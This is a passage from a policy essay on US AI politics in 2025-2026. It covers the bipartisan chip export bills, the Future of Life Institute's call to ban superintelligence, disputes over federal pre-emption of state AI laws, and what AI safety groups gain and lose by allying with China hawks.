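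All three bills have sponsors from both parties: Banks and Warren for AI OVERWATCH, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster for the Chip Security Act, and Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim for MATCH. Heritage Action, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation urged House Republican leaders to include all three, according to The Daily Signal's *Heritage Action Joins Letter Urging AI Protections Against China* (2026). On the safety side, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, citing an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and mentioning missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. Like the GAIN letter, the endorsement doesn't discuss losing control of AI.

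Nvidia's industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, though Nvidia has since announced tracking software for some customers abroad. Some conservatives also objected. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued that the defence bill should leave the chip industry alone. The White House contributed the language on overseas data centres to AI OVERWATCH but had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

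The Chip Security Act could help cooperation advocates as well as hawks, because inspectors checking an agreement with China would also need to know where chips are.

The MATCH Act could make bargaining harder. It would give allies 150 days to adopt similar limits before the United States imposed its own on their companies. It would also write existing equipment controls into law, so no president could lift them alone, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. That suits hawks who fear Trump will trade the controls away, but it is a loss for anyone who hopes a president might relax them in return for limits on dangerous AI. Negotiators have already softened one part of the bill, so that foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned outright from doing so.

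AI OVERWATCH may change less than its supporters suggest. Eastland describes a ban lasting at least 18 months on chips of Blackwell quality, which are a generation ahead of the H200s that Trump has allowed. Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwells to China now. He has suggested that sales might begin in two or three years, and if the ban lasted only 18 months, it would end before then, in mid-2028. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a much stricter version that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips.

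Safety groups can't claim much of the credit for this progress. The alliance had already drafted the bills and found sponsors, but momentum grew in November after Democrats won Congress.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

While some safety groups worked with hawks on chips, the Future of Life Institute looked for allies who wanted to stop superintelligence. Its statement of 22 October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

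The signatories were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Others included Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The announcement highlights no union leaders, although unions later joined the campaign to protect state AI laws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures.

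The statement drew such a broad group of signatories in large part because it doesn't mention China, say whether the United States should stop if others continue, or propose a treaty or a way to detect cheating. Signing it doesn't commit Bannon to a deal with Beijing or Rice to Bannon's politics. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reports that the preamble lists "national security risks" among its concerns, which gives hawks their own reason to sign.

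Tegmark defended the vagueness because he thinks lawyers can settle the definitions once there is the political will for a ban, as legislators did for child pornography after people agreed that it should be illegal. One person who declined to sign, apparently an OpenAI employee, answered that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how work on it differs from other AI development. This person also expected a ban to make companies or countries work in secret, which would make the technology more dangerous. Tegmark's analogy doesn't address the concern about secrecy, because a ban on superintelligence would have to work in countries that never agreed to it.

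The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated approach. Tegmark summarised this as 95 percent not wanting "a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people can dislike unregulated development without opposing a race. The poll is decent evidence that caution is popular, but not that Americans would accept a ban if China kept developing superintelligence.

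Some of the alliance's rhetoric may also have lost it support. The email to signatories urged them to take the future back "from Big Tech", which one reader thought would put off sympathetic employees of those companies. Tegmark knew someone at a leading laboratory who would have signed but feared professional consequences. An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues who signed had nothing to fear. These individual accounts don't show how many people stayed away for either reason.

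### Defending state AI laws

Hawks and cooperation advocates found it easier to agree on opposing federal pre-emption, in which the federal government overrides state AI laws. Neither camp had to change its view of China, and both wanted some rules for American companies at a time when Congress had passed few.

The first big fight was over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. Amodei argued against it in The New York Times that June. The AI advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode signed a letter against it with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

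Trump then asked Congress to put a single federal standard in the defence bill, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Opponents included 280 state legislators, 176 of them Democrats and 103 Republicans, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that by early December 2025 Republican leaders had given up on using the bill for pre-emption. The hawks' opponents therefore failed to get pre-emption into the bill, which also left out the hawks' GAIN measure.

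Trump turned to an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' federal broadband money. Bannon criticised it, as did the governors of Florida and California, Ron DeSantis and Gavin Newsom, who disagree on most issues (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). DeSantis later told Florida agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harms from AI companions, although the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

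The alliance is broad because its members want to protect different laws. Parents' groups care about chatbots and children, artists care about copies of their work, and safety groups care most about rules for powerful models. A federal bill could divide them by protecting only some of these laws.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave alone laws that protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Child-safety groups could accept that more easily than people worried about catastrophe could, unless the federal rules on those three subjects were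 strong.

A different bargain could divide the alliance the other way. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework yet for frontier AI, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws. Someone who expected a catastrophe within a few years might reasonably accept that trade, while a group concerned with children or privacy would have little reason to.

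In November, Trahan tried to resolve the dispute with a revised plan that would make federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Technology companies dislike the plan because they would still face different rules in different states, and Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of the month. So far, the alliance has been good at blocking bills but has not yet shown that it can pass one.

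### What each side pays for its allies

Safety groups that use hawkish language seem to be received better in Washington. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Blackburn, lists Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode alongside Concerned Women for America as backers of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. This shows which words the groups think will work, but not that those words changed any votes, since legislators such as Banks had their own reasons to restrict China.

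The language may lose them goodwill among Chinese researchers. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms in China or other places where it doesn't sell its products. The ban applies wherever the company operates. Anthropic feared that Beijing could force such companies to share data, and that the companies could use Claude to train rival models. The second worry looked well founded within months, when Anthropic made its distillation allegations.

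Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who had worked on Claude for about a year, left for Google DeepMind that month. (He is not the researcher of the same name who left OpenAI for Tencent.) In a blog post in October, he attributed about 40 percent of his decision to what he called Anthropic's anti-Chinese statements. He objected especially to a recent announcement that he said had described China as an "adversarial nation", though he thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description. He attributed the rest of his decision to internal matters that he didn't explain.

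Yao's account is good evidence that such language can drive away a valued colleague, but it is only one case. He also moved to another American company, so the United States didn't lose his skills. He complained about how Anthropic described China, which suggests that a company could keep some restrictions and do less damage by wording them carefully.

The effect on joint safety work is harder to establish. Chinese researchers may hesitate to share results with people who seem to want safety rules in order to contain China, and Chinese advocates of caution may lose influence if colleagues associate them with American hawks. The remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai is consistent with these concerns, but it is an anecdote. Better evidence would be a fall in joint papers or attendance at scientific dialogues after particular American announcements. The official dialogue went ahead in 2026, so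 hawkish policy doesn't end all contact.

Allying with hawks has also lost safety groups some support at home. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024) accused think tanks linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, of using their access to Biden's White House to promote an AI arms race. The person who shared Tegmark's post on the Effective Altruism Forum no longer identified with the movement because they had the impression that most of its money and influence was on the racing side.

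Cooperation advocates are instead accused of naivety. One critic of Tegmark's post complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a global halt, had left others to work out the details of an unprecedented treaty while Russia was at war and China threatened Taiwan. The critic would have preferred something like the Iran nuclear deal or New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The charge of vagueness became less fair a month later, when Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a draft treaty with numerical limits. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and New START has expired, so the critic's models weren't secure either. But the critic was right that a good argument for a treaty isn't enough to win the political support it needs.

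They also face the suspicion that they help Beijing, as when Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy. Supporters of hawkish policies can face the same accusation. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* argued that by passing AI OVERWATCH, Washington risked "doing Beijing's work for it", because a ban would push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips. Both charges are claims about what a policy would do, and they are worth answering only as such.

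### Whether safety policy has gained or lost

The split seems to have widened support for AI safety more than it has weakened policy. Heritage Action would probably not campaign for a joint halt with China, and few of the religious leaders who signed the 2025 statement would have much to say about chipmaking equipment. By arguing separately, the two camps have reached people whom a single programme could not easily have recruited. Bannon is the extreme example, since he gave GAIN a platform, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence and opposed Trump's order on state laws.

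The support is lopsided, though. The chip bills, the federal measures closest to becoming law, restrict China, while proposals to restrain American laboratories are still pending. Cooperation advocates can fairly complain that the alliance with hawks has so far delivered only the hawks' half of the programme. But it is much harder to show that a united community would have won more. It would have faced the same president and companies that defeated the alliance's first chip bill, despite support from senators of both parties.

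The next Congress will show whether support for chip limits extends to safety rules at home. In November, members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which wants to reduce AI's risks without giving up American leadership. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, Trahan's new draft of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. A vote on that clause would help show whether the Republicans who voted to keep chips from China also support domestic safety rules.
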